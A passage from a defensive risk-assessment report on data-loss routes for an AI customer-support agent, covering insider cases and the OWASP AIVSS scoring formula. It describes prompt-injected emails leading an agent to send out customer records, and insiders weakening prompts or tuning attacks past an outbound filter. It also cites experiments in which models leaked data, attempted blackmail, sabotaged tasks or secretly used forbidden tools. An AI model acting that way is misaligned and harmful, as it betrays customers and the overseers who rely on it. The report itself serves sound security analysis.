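|---|---|---|
| None | 200 injected emails, 1% obeyed, 5% of those missed by the filter | 9.5% |
| Weakens the system prompt | Model obeys 5% instead of 1% | 39% |
| Hides instructions in customer notes that the agent reads 1,000 times a year | 1,200 attempts instead of 200 | 45% |
| Switches off the outbound filter | Filter misses everything | 87% |
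| Widens the database permissions | Each loss costs $500,000 instead of $50,000 | 9.5% |

The 45% is probably too high, because the agent would read the same hidden text each time, and a text that fails once will often fail again. Wider permissions don't change the likelihood, but they raise the email route's expected cost from $5,000 to $50,000 a year.

Sabotage of this kind is rare, which limits the risk it adds. If there is a 1% chance that an insider has deliberately weakened the prompt for the year, the risk from the email route rises only from 9.5% to 9.8%. Well-meant edits may matter more. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies lessons from personnel security to AI, describes "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers modify a system's prompts over time until its behaviour changes. If there is a 20% chance that such an edit has the same effect, the risk reaches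 15.5%, and a company that looks only for saboteurs will miss most of this increase.

Model tests seldom cover insider access. They usually measure how often an attack works for someone who can send text to the model but can't see or change how the application is set up. An insider may be able to read the system prompt, see which replies the filter blocks and practise attacks on a copy of the agent. Suppose an employee who has done this succeeds with 10% of emails and knows a format that the filter always misses. By sending twenty emails, the employee would have an 88% chance of getting customer records.

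The danger comes from employees who can't open the database but can read the agent's settings or write to it. Someone who can already export the customer table has no reason to go to this trouble. If another 60 employees could get records through the agent, and each carried the same 1 in 2,000 risk, the insider likelihood would rise from 2% to 4.9%. Connecting an agent to a database can therefore increase the number of insiders, even though nobody's official access has changed.

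### Three documented cases

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best documented of the three because the evidence was heard at trial. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how Ding, a software engineer, uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 Ding was setting up another company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

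A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling that no trial evidence indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties.

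In September Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, fined $2,500 and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

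For a risk estimate, what Ding did matters more than the legal label, which changed within eight months for the same acts. The restitution is also a poor measure of the loss, since it does not account for what a competitor could do with the designs. Ding had worked at Google for three years before the uploads began, so a check at the time of hiring would probably have found nothing. An assessor who counted known insider thefts in 2022 would also have missed this one.

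In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI attributed this to one unauthorised edit, saying that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the bot's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or give a motive, so the evidence does not establish sabotage. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

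Even a thorough test of Grok's resistance to outside attackers would not have predicted this, because the model was following its operator's instructions. The equivalent for the support agent would be a new instruction in its system prompt to copy every reply to an outside address.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Online posts had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called such claims exaggerated and said its commercial products were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. A company has reasons to play down an incident in public and to put a high value on it in court, so an assessor should treat neither figure as a measured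 loss.

The cases show that insiders have copied AI secrets, changed a live prompt and damaged a training run. They aren't enough to calculate a yearly rate, because each company also had many employees who did nothing of the kind, and nobody knows how many similar acts at other companies stayed secret.

### What surveys and breach counts measure

The closest thing to a current base rate is a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix, described in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026). The respondents came from several continents and worked for companies with more than 1,000 staff. Of the 600 companies, 587 reported an insider incident. On average, 43% of a company's incidents were careless or accidental acts by employees and other trusted users, 29% were deliberate abuse by those users, and 28% came from AI or other autonomous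 systems.

The 98% chance of an incident is not directly comparable with the support agent's 2%. Trellix asked about insider incidents of any kind anywhere in a large company, while the 2% covers one kind of loss and forty people. To compare them, the company needs a rate per person.

Suppose the incidents all happened within a year and employees caused them independently. If every company had 1,000 employees, a rate of about 1 in 260 per person would produce Trellix's result. With 10,000 employees each, the rate would be about 1 in 2,600. For a group of forty people, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be 14% at the first rate and 1.5% at the second. Both figures include incidents in which no customer records left the company. The survey is therefore compatible with 2%, but also with figures several times higher or lower.

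Breach datasets record confirmed losses but not how many people could have caused them. Verizon's 2024 breach report, an older edition, covered 10,626 confirmed breaches and attributed 35% to people inside the organisation, up from 20% a year earlier. About three-quarters of those insider breaches were errors. Verizon linked a rise in recorded errors to new contributors that collect legally required breach notices, so the data changed along with the behaviour. The insiders' share also does not measure how often insiders cause breaches. If outside attackers caused fewer breaches, that share would rise even if no employee acted differently.

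In September 2026 the technology publisher O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals for Loukides's *The State of AI Security* (2026). The results, as Markovic (2026) reports them in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*, mostly cover what respondents worry about. Among their main concerns, 49% named data leaking through commercial AI tools and only 11% named prompt injection. Loukides thinks 11% is low and points to a study in which about 1% of résumés contained hidden text aimed at AI.

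The 49% and the 11% are not suitable weights for the insider and model routes. A respondent whose company has no agent that reads strangers' emails has little reason to worry about prompt injection, however dangerous it is for the support agent. Respondents also worried less about some attacks they saw often. In the past year, 55% had encountered AI-written phishing, which an outsider can use to get an employee's password, but only a quarter put it among their top concerns.

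The survey is more useful on careless behaviour. More than half of respondents said that co-workers at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools. At companies with a comprehensive AI policy, 17% of respondents called this widespread, compared with 35% at companies with a basic policy. The figure was also close to 35% at companies with no policy, so a basic policy may achieve very little. But companies that write comprehensive policies probably also train their staff better and block more websites, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate these effects.

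In the support agent example, a worker who pastes a customer's complaint into an unapproved chatbot has arguably already caused the loss event, because the records have reached a company with no right to them. An estimate of 1 in 2,000 per person is far too low to cover such cases in an office where the practice is widespread. If the estimate excludes them, the company should say so next to the 2% and keep a separate figure for them.

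### Hidden incidents and vendors' figures

Deliberate insiders hide what they do. Martin and Mercer argue that organisations therefore systematically underestimate insider activity, because they mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that nothing happened. Companies in Trellix's survey took an average of about seven hours to detect an insider incident and eight more to respond, but these averages can only include incidents they detected. Ding's uploads continued for about eleven months, and the files were still available to download in December 2023.

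Concealment also distorts the recorded proportions of careless and deliberate incidents. Suppose companies discover 80% of careless incidents, since people often report their own mistakes, but only 40% of deliberate ones. Trellix's 43 careless and 29 deliberate incidents in every hundred would then stand for about 54 and 73 real ones, so deliberate incidents would outnumber careless ones instead of the reverse. These discovery rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without knowing about the incidents companies missed.

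More monitoring would reveal more of these incidents, but companies can't always add it. Privacy, legal and compliance limits were the most common barrier to detection in Trellix's survey, named by 46% of respondents.

A clean record at the company barely helps in estimating the risk. If none of its forty people caused a known loss in five years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly likelihood of a loss from any of them is still 45%. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of 1 in 2,000 per person per year would take about 6,000 person-years without a loss, or 150 years for forty people. Even then, the bound would hold only if the company had noticed every loss.

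Vendors' surveys, by contrast, tend to count too much. Trellix sells security products and benefits if insider risk looks common. Of the companies it surveyed, 95% linked at least one insider incident in the previous year to an AI agent or a similar system. Pogorelec notes that this includes any linked incident, so it doesn't show how many were serious. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too*, reports a figure of 47% for data exposure through AI tools, from BlackFog, which sells software to stop data leaving companies. Despite the similar headlines, an assessor can't average this with Trellix's 95%, which concerns insider incidents linked to autonomous systems.

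Growth figures need the same care. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports a 93% rise in employees attempting to upload sensitive data. If the number of employees who use AI tools had also nearly doubled, users would be no more careless on average than before. A company's software may also block the upload, so an attempt doesn't always lead to a loss.

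Vendors' figures still have some use, since a survey with a stated sample and a clear definition can show which kinds of incident companies notice. For the support agent, giving a range reflects the uncertainty in the evidence. With per-person rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400, the insider likelihood runs from 0.4% to 9.5%, and the total for all three routes runs from 13.5% to 21.4% if the routes are independent. At the upper end, insiders would be as likely to cause a loss as injected emails.

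### The case for treating an AI agent as an insider

In Trellix's survey, 78% of respondents included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. An agent logs in, reaches sensitive systems and acts for a person with that person's permissions.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that AI models can meet two conditions drawn from US government definitions of an insider. An insider has authorised access to an organisation's resources and takes actions that can damage the organisation, deliberately or not. AI models meet the first condition because government agencies already give them access to classified networks and sensitive data. For the second, the memo cites experiments in which models leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks or secretly tried to use tools that were off limits. Models also make ordinary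 mistakes, which can meet the second condition because the damage need not be deliberate.

Because the definitions cover unintended harm, the argument holds whether or not a model has intentions. It also doesn't depend on how often models misbehave. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in adversarial experiments may not carry over to real use. The argument shows that an agent counts as an insider, which is a weaker claim than that it is likely to cause harm.

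Martin and Mercer reach a similar conclusion from a different definition. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and replacing "person" with "entity" extends the definition to AI. They compare insiders by how deliberate their acts are, how far an outsider directs them, how well they hide, when they became harmful and how much access they have. The support agent is an unusual insider by these measures because it has broad access, it leaves detailed logs, and a stranger can direct it with a single email.

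Both papers recommend borrowing from personnel security, the practice of managing risk from trusted staff. Martin and Mercer divide its measures into those taken before granting trust, those that continue afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. Before giving the support agent access to the database, the company would test the agent with the tools and permissions it will have in use, as Pistillo and colleagues also recommend. Afterwards, the company would monitor the agent's actions and be ready to block them.

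Most known human insiders turn harmful after they join. An AI system can also change after deployment, through an update, new data or an edited prompt, so testing it once before launch is not enough. People tend to collect permissions as they change roles, and an agent can too if people add tools without removing old ones. In O'Reilly's survey, the top worry about agents was that they had excessive permissions or no obvious owner.

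Pistillo and colleagues find that most US government rules on insiders still refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes built on them may not cover AI models. Companies have updated their definition of an insider faster than their safeguards. In Trellix's survey, 68% of respondents said their policies don't address AI risks very well, and 52% had no insider-risk strategy in operation.

A risk estimate can't treat AI agents like human staff, although Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff. One employee who decides to steal data doesn't make 39 colleagues do so, but forty copies of an agent run on the same model, so a technique that deceives one will probably deceive the rest. If each copy had a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing in a year and they always failed together, the chance of at least one failure would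 be 0.05%, compared with about 2% if they failed independently, but all forty would fail at once. The company therefore can't estimate the risk from agents by multiplying a rate per agent by the number of agents.

Several safeguards used on human insiders also have no direct equivalent for AI agents. An AI system has no criminal record or debts to check, and Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear whether anyone could hold it accountable. The threat of dismissal or prison won't deter an agent, though a company can try to deter outsiders who might manipulate it. There is also less evidence about AI systems than about people, whom psychologists have studied for over a century.

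The agent is easier to assess than an employee in one respect. In a test environment, the company can give the agent 3,000 chances to steal the customer table, count how often it does so, and repeat the test after each update. The company can't do this with a support worker. This is a good reason to estimate the agent's behaviour with the methods for testing models, even if the security team manages it as an insider.

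### Counting each misbehaviour once

If a deceived agent counts as both a faulty model and an insider, the estimate can include the same leak twice. Published frameworks differ on where such a leak belongs. Delaney and colleagues treat AI misbehaviour and human insider threats as separate categories. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which they quote, includes theft and sabotage by models among insider threats.

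Either arrangement can work, as long as the assessor keeps to one. For the support agent, the company assigns each loss to whatever sets off the harmful action:

| What happens | Counted under |
|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the agent send out records | Model |
| The agent confuses two customers, with no attacker involved | Model |
| An attacker exploits a server flaw and rewrites the agent's prompt | Software |
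| A support worker tricks the agent into exporting records | Insider |
| Someone uses a stolen employee password to open the database | Insider |

Under this rule, the insider figure covers only people and their accounts, not an agent's own misbehaviour. A person's earlier mistake that only makes an attack easier doesn't count as a separate route. If an administrator forgets to switch the filter back on and a stranger's email attack then succeeds, the loss still counts under the model, and the forgotten filter counts as a common cause. If the administrator switched the filter off to steal data through the agent, the loss counts under insiders.

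Counting an AI agent as both a model and an insider can inflate the total. This could happen if the security team classifies the agent as an insider and adds its 9.5% to the insider route, while the AI team keeps the same 9.5% under the model. If the assessor then treats the two entries as independent, the total rises from 14.9% to 22.9%, although the application hasn't changed.

The problem is harder to notice when the insider rate comes from a survey that already counts AI as an insider. If the company's 2% had come from data with Trellix's mix of incidents, autonomous systems would account for 28% of it. Removing that share would leave about 1.4% for people and lower the total from 14.9% to 14.4%. The company should check how a survey defines "insider" before using its figures.

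The rule also shows that the estimate does not yet include replies that mix up two customers without any attack, because the support agent's 9.5% covers only injected emails. These replies need their own entry under the model, based on tests with ordinary emails.

### What developers would have to disclose

AI developers, who often use their most capable models internally before release, may eventually provide better public data on insiders. In an April 2026 proposal, Delaney and colleagues offer a guide to the reports on internal use that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice call for. The laws leave developers much discretion over what to include, and Delaney and colleagues deliberately ask for more than the legal minimum.

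It organises the evidence about insiders by means, motive and opportunity. For means, developers would report how much more an internal model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network than public models could, and whether it refuses clearly harmful requests even from authorised staff. For motive, they would summarise background checks for high-risk roles, list security violations whether or not anyone meant harm, and report how many people were flagged as a concern, as far as employment and privacy law allows.

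The section on opportunity comes closest to providing the inputs for a risk calculation. Developers would state roughly how many employees and contractors have each level of access, from querying the model to retraining it or handling its weights. They would separately count those who can use versions with weaker safety filters. They would also describe logging, approvals by more than one person, training against manipulation, tests that simulate an insider working with a foreign intelligence service, and any breaches.

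Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers send the insider material to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of the safeguards could help a malicious employee get around them. This precaution is sensible, but it means a company buying a developer's model could not use the data to estimate its own exposure. The proposal also leaves out harm that insiders cause without using their access to internal models, such as when an employee exports a customer table directly.

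The support agent's company can still use the idea of counting people by level of access. Its forty insiders might be 30 support workers who open one record at a time, six analysts who can export the whole table, and four administrators who can change the prompt, the permissions and the filter. The average rate of 1 in 2,000 doesn't show these differences. A support worker's mistake may expose one customer, while an administrator can raise the risk from every injected email.

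The company can also act on access counts without knowing the true rate. If ten of the forty people don't need access to customer records and everyone carries the same risk, removing their access lowers the insider likelihood from 2% to 1.5%. If the true rate is five times as high, the same change lowers the likelihood from 9.5% to 7.2%.

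## Expert judgement: scoring systems and official guidance

The insider likelihood for the support agent rested largely on judgement, because no record shows how often a particular group of employees will cause a loss. A company with few tests and an incomplete list of components has to rely on judgement for the other routes too. Scoring systems are meant to make such judgements consistent by having every assessor answer the same questions and combining the answers in a fixed formula. Government guidance mostly lists what an organisation should consider.

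### How AIVSS scores a flaw in an agent

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software risks, has designed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. That version was still current in July, according to *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026), an article from the security company Spektion.

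AIVSS is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in an agent than in ordinary software. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but OWASP calls it catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor without anyone's approval.

An assessor begins with a flaw's CVSS base score, which combines impact and exploitability. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), a comparison of four scoring systems, defines exploitability as how difficult a flaw is to exploit for an attacker who knows it exists. OWASP accepts only version 4.0 of CVSS, which separates harm to the attacked system from harm to systems connected to it.

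The assessor then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The table shows what earns the lowest and highest scores, how OWASP rates the agent in its example of tool misuse, and one plausible set of ratings for the support agent.

| Factor | Scores 0 if the agent... | Scores 1 if the agent... | OWASP's example | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | needs a person's approval for every action | acts alone in live systems | 1 | 1 |
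| Tools | has read-only tools or none | has broad, powerful tools | 1 | 0.5 |
| Language | accepts only structured inputs | plans and uses tools from plain-language prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Context | ignores its surroundings | bases decisions on broad signals | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | always responds to an input in the same way | varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | leaves a full trace of its decisions | leaves no way to find out why it acted | 1 | 0.5 |
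| Persistence | has no memory | remembers across sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | uses one fixed account | can take on other roles | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | works alone | belongs to a complex group of agents | 1 | 0 |
| Self-modification | has a fixed configuration | can change its tools or write and run code | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | **9.0** | **4.5** |

If *C* is the CVSS score, *F* the factor sum and *T* a threat multiplier, the agent's abilities add an uplift *U*:

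$$U = (10 - C) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T$$

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if working attack code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. A mitigation factor *M* then scales the result:

$$\text{AIVSS} = (C + U) \times M$$

*M* is 1.00 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP's defaults are *T* = 0.97 and *M* = 1.00. The assessor rounds the score to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS, so 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical.

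In OWASP's tool-misuse example, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent on the public internet, and the agent uses its code-generation tools to infect the company's internal systems. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4, which is 0.6 below the maximum. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52, so the final score with no mitigation is 9.9.

If the company required a person to approve everything this agent does, autonomy would fall from 1 to 0 and the factor sum from 9 to 8. The uplift would be 0.47, and the score would still round to 9.9. Human approval is one of the most important safeguards for an agent, but it would have no visible effect on the score unless the assessor also changed the CVSS score or the mitigation factor.

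### Small flaws with high scores

OWASP calls an agent's abilities a "force multiplier", but the formula adds to the CVSS score instead of multiplying it, and it adds most to the mildest flaws. This is easier to see after rearranging the formula. With a factor sum of 9, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, it becomes

$$\text{AIVSS} = 8.73 + 0.127\,C$$

Every flaw in such an agent therefore scores at least 8.7, even a harmless bug with a CVSS score of 0. A flaw reaches 9.0, the start of the critical band, at a CVSS score of about 2.1, but 1.8 is enough because OWASP rounds the result before assigning a band. A flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 gets 9.0, and one with 9.8 gets 10.0. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a security team that followed this advice would give both flaws the same priority.

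OWASP's own ten examples show the same compression. Under CVSS, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low, while under AIVSS, seven are critical and three high. Agents may well be that dangerous, but a scale that rates everything high or critical does little to help a team decide what to fix first.

In the lowest-scoring scenario in the set, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. Its CVSS score is 2.1 and its AIVSS score is 7.1, just inside the high band. OWASP reaches the AIVSS score by rating self-modification at 1, on the grounds that the assistant updates its own goal. Under OWASP's criteria, a 1 requires the ability to alter tools or control flow, or to generate or run code. A rating of 0.5, for an agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration, seems closer. That would lower the score to 6.7, which is medium.

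When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent instead of focusing on a patch. This is good advice for prompt injection, since nobody can fully patch a model's tendency to follow instructions. It works less well for ordinary software flaws. If a company fixes a bug in its mail connector, attackers can no longer use that bug, whatever the agent is allowed to do. But if the assessor represented the fix by setting the CVSS score to 0, the formula would still score the bug 6.3 in an agent with OWASP's ratings for the online assistant.

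Some abilities also count twice. OWASP tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach through its tools when they rate the flaw's impact for CVSS. In the tool-misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development tools raises the CVSS score and also receives the maximum score for both tools and multi-agent interaction.

The threat multiplier is almost the same for a flaw with published attack code as for one that attackers are using. OWASP argues that attacks on agents are often written in plain language and need no technical preparation, and that AI can quickly turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. This is plausible for injected emails, but the difference still matters for software flaws, because attackers use so few of the recorded ones.

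OWASP is also inconsistent about whether the ten factors describe the agent or the particular flaw. It first says that the assessor rates the system, but its examples give the language factor a 0 when natural language plays no part in the attack. If the assessor rates the agent as a whole, all its flaws share one factor sum. With the same threat multiplier and mitigation factor, AIVSS then ranks them in the same order as CVSS, apart from ties caused by rounding. AIVSS can change the order only when the ratings differ from flaw to flaw, or when a company compares several agents.

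### What safeguards do to the score

OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", but the final score can fall below it. Strong mitigation lowers the tool-misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6, below its CVSS score of 9.4. It makes sense for good safeguards to lower the score, since the CVSS base score ignores them, but this means the base score isn't a floor.

For an agent with a factor sum of 9 and the default threat multiplier, the label that the assessor gives to the safeguards almost decides the severity band on its own:

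| Safeguards | Mitigation factor | Lowest and highest possible score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or none | 1.00 | 8.7 to 10.0 | High or critical |
| Partial | 0.83 | 7.2 to 8.3 | High |
| Strong | 0.67 | 5.8 to 6.7 | Medium |

The upper limits apply to any agent. No flaw can be rated critical if the safeguards are partial, or rated high or critical if they are strong. The most consequential judgement in the procedure is therefore which of three labels to give the safeguards.

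OWASP reserves its best label, "strong", for safeguards that work under real operating conditions and that the company has validated. Where possible, a strong safeguard should also block actions when it fails. The support agent's outbound filter counts only as partial because an administrator can switch it off.

The lower limit of 0.67 reflects OWASP's judgement that no safeguard can remove all the risk that an agent's abilities add. OWASP calls the value a "provisional anchor" agreed among the designers, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work. For now, the formula cannot represent a safeguard that nearly closes a route, such as removing the agent's access to the database.

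### Two assessors and one support agent

To score the support agent's email route, an assessor first needs a CVSS score for the agent's tendency to obey instructions in emails. The assessor can work this out directly, as OWASP does for the invented scenarios in its AIVSS examples, although Westcott writes that AIVSS depends on a published CVE. Another option is to borrow values from comparable published flaws, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do for the steps in their attack trees.

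Suppose two assessors agree on a CVSS score of 6.9 and on partial mitigation. The first uses the ratings in the table above, which add up to 4.5. The second gives full marks for tools, because the agent can query a database, for context, because it draws on whole emails and customer histories, and for non-determinism, because nobody has tested its guardrails. The second assessor's factor sum is 6.0. The results are

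$$(6.9 + 3.1 \times 0.45 \times 0.97) \times 0.83 = 6.9$$

$$(6.9 + 3.1 \times 0.60 \times 0.97) \times 0.83 = 7.2$$

The first assessor rates the route medium and the second rates it high. OWASP says companies should act on differences that cross a band boundary, such as 6.8 versus 7.2. Here the whole difference comes from three defensible half-point disagreements.

The AIVSS score barely changes with some factors that greatly affect the yearly likelihood. If the company received a hundred times as many injected emails, the score would stay the same, because the formula has no term for the number of attempts. If a person checked every reply and caught 80% of those containing stolen records, the yearly likelihood for the email route would fall from 9.5% to 2.0%. In AIVSS, autonomy would drop to 0 and the first assessor's score would go from 6.9 to 6.6, a difference that OWASP tells companies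 to ignore. If the check also persuaded the assessor to call the safeguards strong, the score would be 5.3, still in the medium band.

AIVSS does rank the support agent's routes sensibly. An unmitigated model-server flaw with a CVSS score of 9.3 gets 9.6, well above the email route. The software route also has the higher expected loss, at $80,000 a year compared with $5,000, but the AIVSS scores can't show that this loss is 16 times as large.

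The system covers insiders only when they attack through the agent. In OWASP's example, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database that a public-relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks internal information. The CVSS score is a moderate 5.8, partly because the attacker needs high privileges. That reduction makes sense for outsiders, who rarely have such privileges, but the employee already has them. The uplift raises the score to 8.9. A support worker who exports the customer table with an ordinary login exploits no software flaw and doesn't use the agent, so the assessor has nothing to score.

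AIVSS also does not combine scores into a rating for the whole application. OWASP warns against averaging the scores because they are ordinal. It proposes that a committee of security, privacy and engineering staff use them together with "qualitative judgment" to classify each system as high, moderate or low risk. It also asks assessors to consider how agents, tools and workflows interact, but the formula has no input for these interactions.

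### How much weight the scores can bear

OWASP acknowledges some of these limits, saying that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 does not represent the same change in real harm or financial loss as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, and that a 9.7 is not meaningfully worse than a 9.4. These warnings concern the final scores, but the inputs have the same problem, because the formula adds ten ordinal ratings as though partial autonomy were exactly half of full autonomy and remembering past sessions mattered as much as being able to rewrite code.

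The experts behind AIVSS rank the risks differently from OWASP's main list. In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to rank its ten core risks to agents. They put access control violations first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and by manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions. The main list in the same document, which OWASP says runs from most to least severe, puts goal manipulation last, so a company that followed that order would address it last. OWASP's description of goal manipulation includes an attack very close to the support agent's email route, in which a message to an inbox that an agent manages makes the agent collect sensitive information, send it back and delete the original email.

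The average ratings for the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the scale. OWASP takes the narrow spread as support for treating the risks as closely connected. It could also mean that the contributors disagreed and their differences cancelled out. If half rank a risk first and half rank it last, its average is in the middle.

Scores also depend on the version of the formula. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payments protocol for AI agents published in August, used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum before making adjustments. One flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 5.0 scored 6.7, so including the agent's abilities made it look less serious than CVSS alone did. Version 0.8 corrects this and gives 9.4 for the same two numbers, with the default threat multiplier and no mitigation. The rating rises from medium to critical although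 the flaw is the same, so anyone who reports an AIVSS score should state the version.

Westcott doubts that most organisations can use AIVSS. OWASP expects assessors to know the system in detail and to have expertise in both AI agents and AI security. Westcott thinks only the developers of an AI product are likely to meet these requirements, but the company that deploys the agent decides its permissions and oversight, which determine many of the ratings. The objection holds even though Spektion sells a competing approach, which monitors how software behaves while it runs.

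OWASP also asks for a new assessment whenever a change might alter the risk. Westcott counted 555 releases of OpenAI's coding tool Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them could have altered the risk, a company would have had to rescore a single flaw at least 15 times. This may overstate the work, because many of the factors describe the agent's permissions and design, which a software update often doesn't change. Model tests need repeating too, but a company can automate them more easily than a discussion among experts.

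Checking expert opinion against what has happened would do more for its credibility than refining the formula. OWASP (2026) did this for a different product, its 2026 list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models, by testing the community's views against thousands of real incidents. The constants in AIVSS have not yet been tested in a comparable way.

### A decision tree instead of a formula

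OWASP is also working with partners on a companion to AIVSS that uses no arithmetic. It follows an existing method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, in which the assessor answers a few questions and looks up the resulting priority. An unfinished draft, *AIVSS*, is available from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. Westcott reports that OWASP already offers a calculator with both methods.

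The draft asks three questions, each with three possible answers:

- Are attackers exploiting the flaw, does a public method exist, or neither?
- Is the agent a "copilot" under close human oversight, a "specialist" with considerable autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems and change its own logic?
- Would the damage be contained, significant or critical for the organisation?

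Each of the 27 combinations leads to one of four priorities: defer, fix on the normal schedule, fix ahead of schedule, or fix immediately. Only one combination leads to deferral, while eight lead to an immediate fix.

The support agent is a specialist, and prompt injection is a well-known attack method. If an injected prompt could make the agent expose many customers' records, the damage would be significant and the company should act ahead of schedule. If the query tool could open only the record of the customer who wrote in, the damage would be contained and the company could keep to its normal schedule. If attackers were already using the method successfully and the tool could still read every record, the company should act immediately.

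This approach avoids the mistake of doing arithmetic with ordinal ratings, and anyone can see which answer led to which priority. Restricting the query tool changes the outcome here, as it should. But the tree has no direct question about safeguards such as the outbound filter. It also handles one flaw at a time, so a company with five flaws gets five priorities but no indication of how likely it is to lose customer records through any of them.

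### Published attack results as an input

In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) try to make expert scoring less subjective by adding evidence from experiments. Their framework covers attacks on machine-learning models, such as contaminating the training data, copying the model or altering its inputs to cause mistakes.

FRAME has three inputs. The first is a questionnaire in which the system's owner describes the system, its protections and how serious different failures would be. A language model first rewrites the questions to suit the application, so the owner does not need to be an expert in attacks on AI. The second input is a fixed map that links each type of attack to the conditions it requires and the harm it causes. Shapira and colleagues drew it up from published research with the help of experts. The third is a dataset of attack success rates from the research literature,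 from which FRAME automatically selects results for similar systems. FRAME then scores and ranks the attacks.

Each questionnaire covers one kind of attacker. The company with the support agent could complete one for a stranger who can only send emails and another for an administrator who can change the prompt. FRAME could then rank the same attack differently for the two, which isn't possible with a single score per flaw. It would still count the insider only as someone who attacks the model. The framework doesn't cover copying the customer table directly or ordinary software flaws in the mail connector.

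Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real applications, including an email security system and a tool that scores feedback for an online shop, and had experts and system owners review the results. They report high accuracy and close agreement with the experts' own analysis. This is good evidence that FRAME can reproduce an expert's ranking for a company that has no such expert. Because the results were compared with opinions rather than incidents, they don't show that the top-ranked attacks cause the most losses.

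Published success rates also need careful interpretation. Researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works than one that fails, and many results concern models that companies no longer use. Even for one current model, the rate in Anthropic's tests depended heavily on the attacker and the task. Choosing results from similar systems reduces this problem but can't remove it, so a company that can test its own application should prefer its own results.

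### What official guidance asks organisations to count

In the United States, NIST is preparing guidance on the cybersecurity of AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft published in December 2025. NIST accepted comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to use them to prepare an initial public draft, so the December text shows the direction of the guidance but does not set final requirements.

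The draft covers three areas. "Secure" is about the problems that arise when an organisation builds AI into its systems. "Defend" is about using AI to improve security, including the difficulties this brings. "Thwart" is about attackers who use AI.

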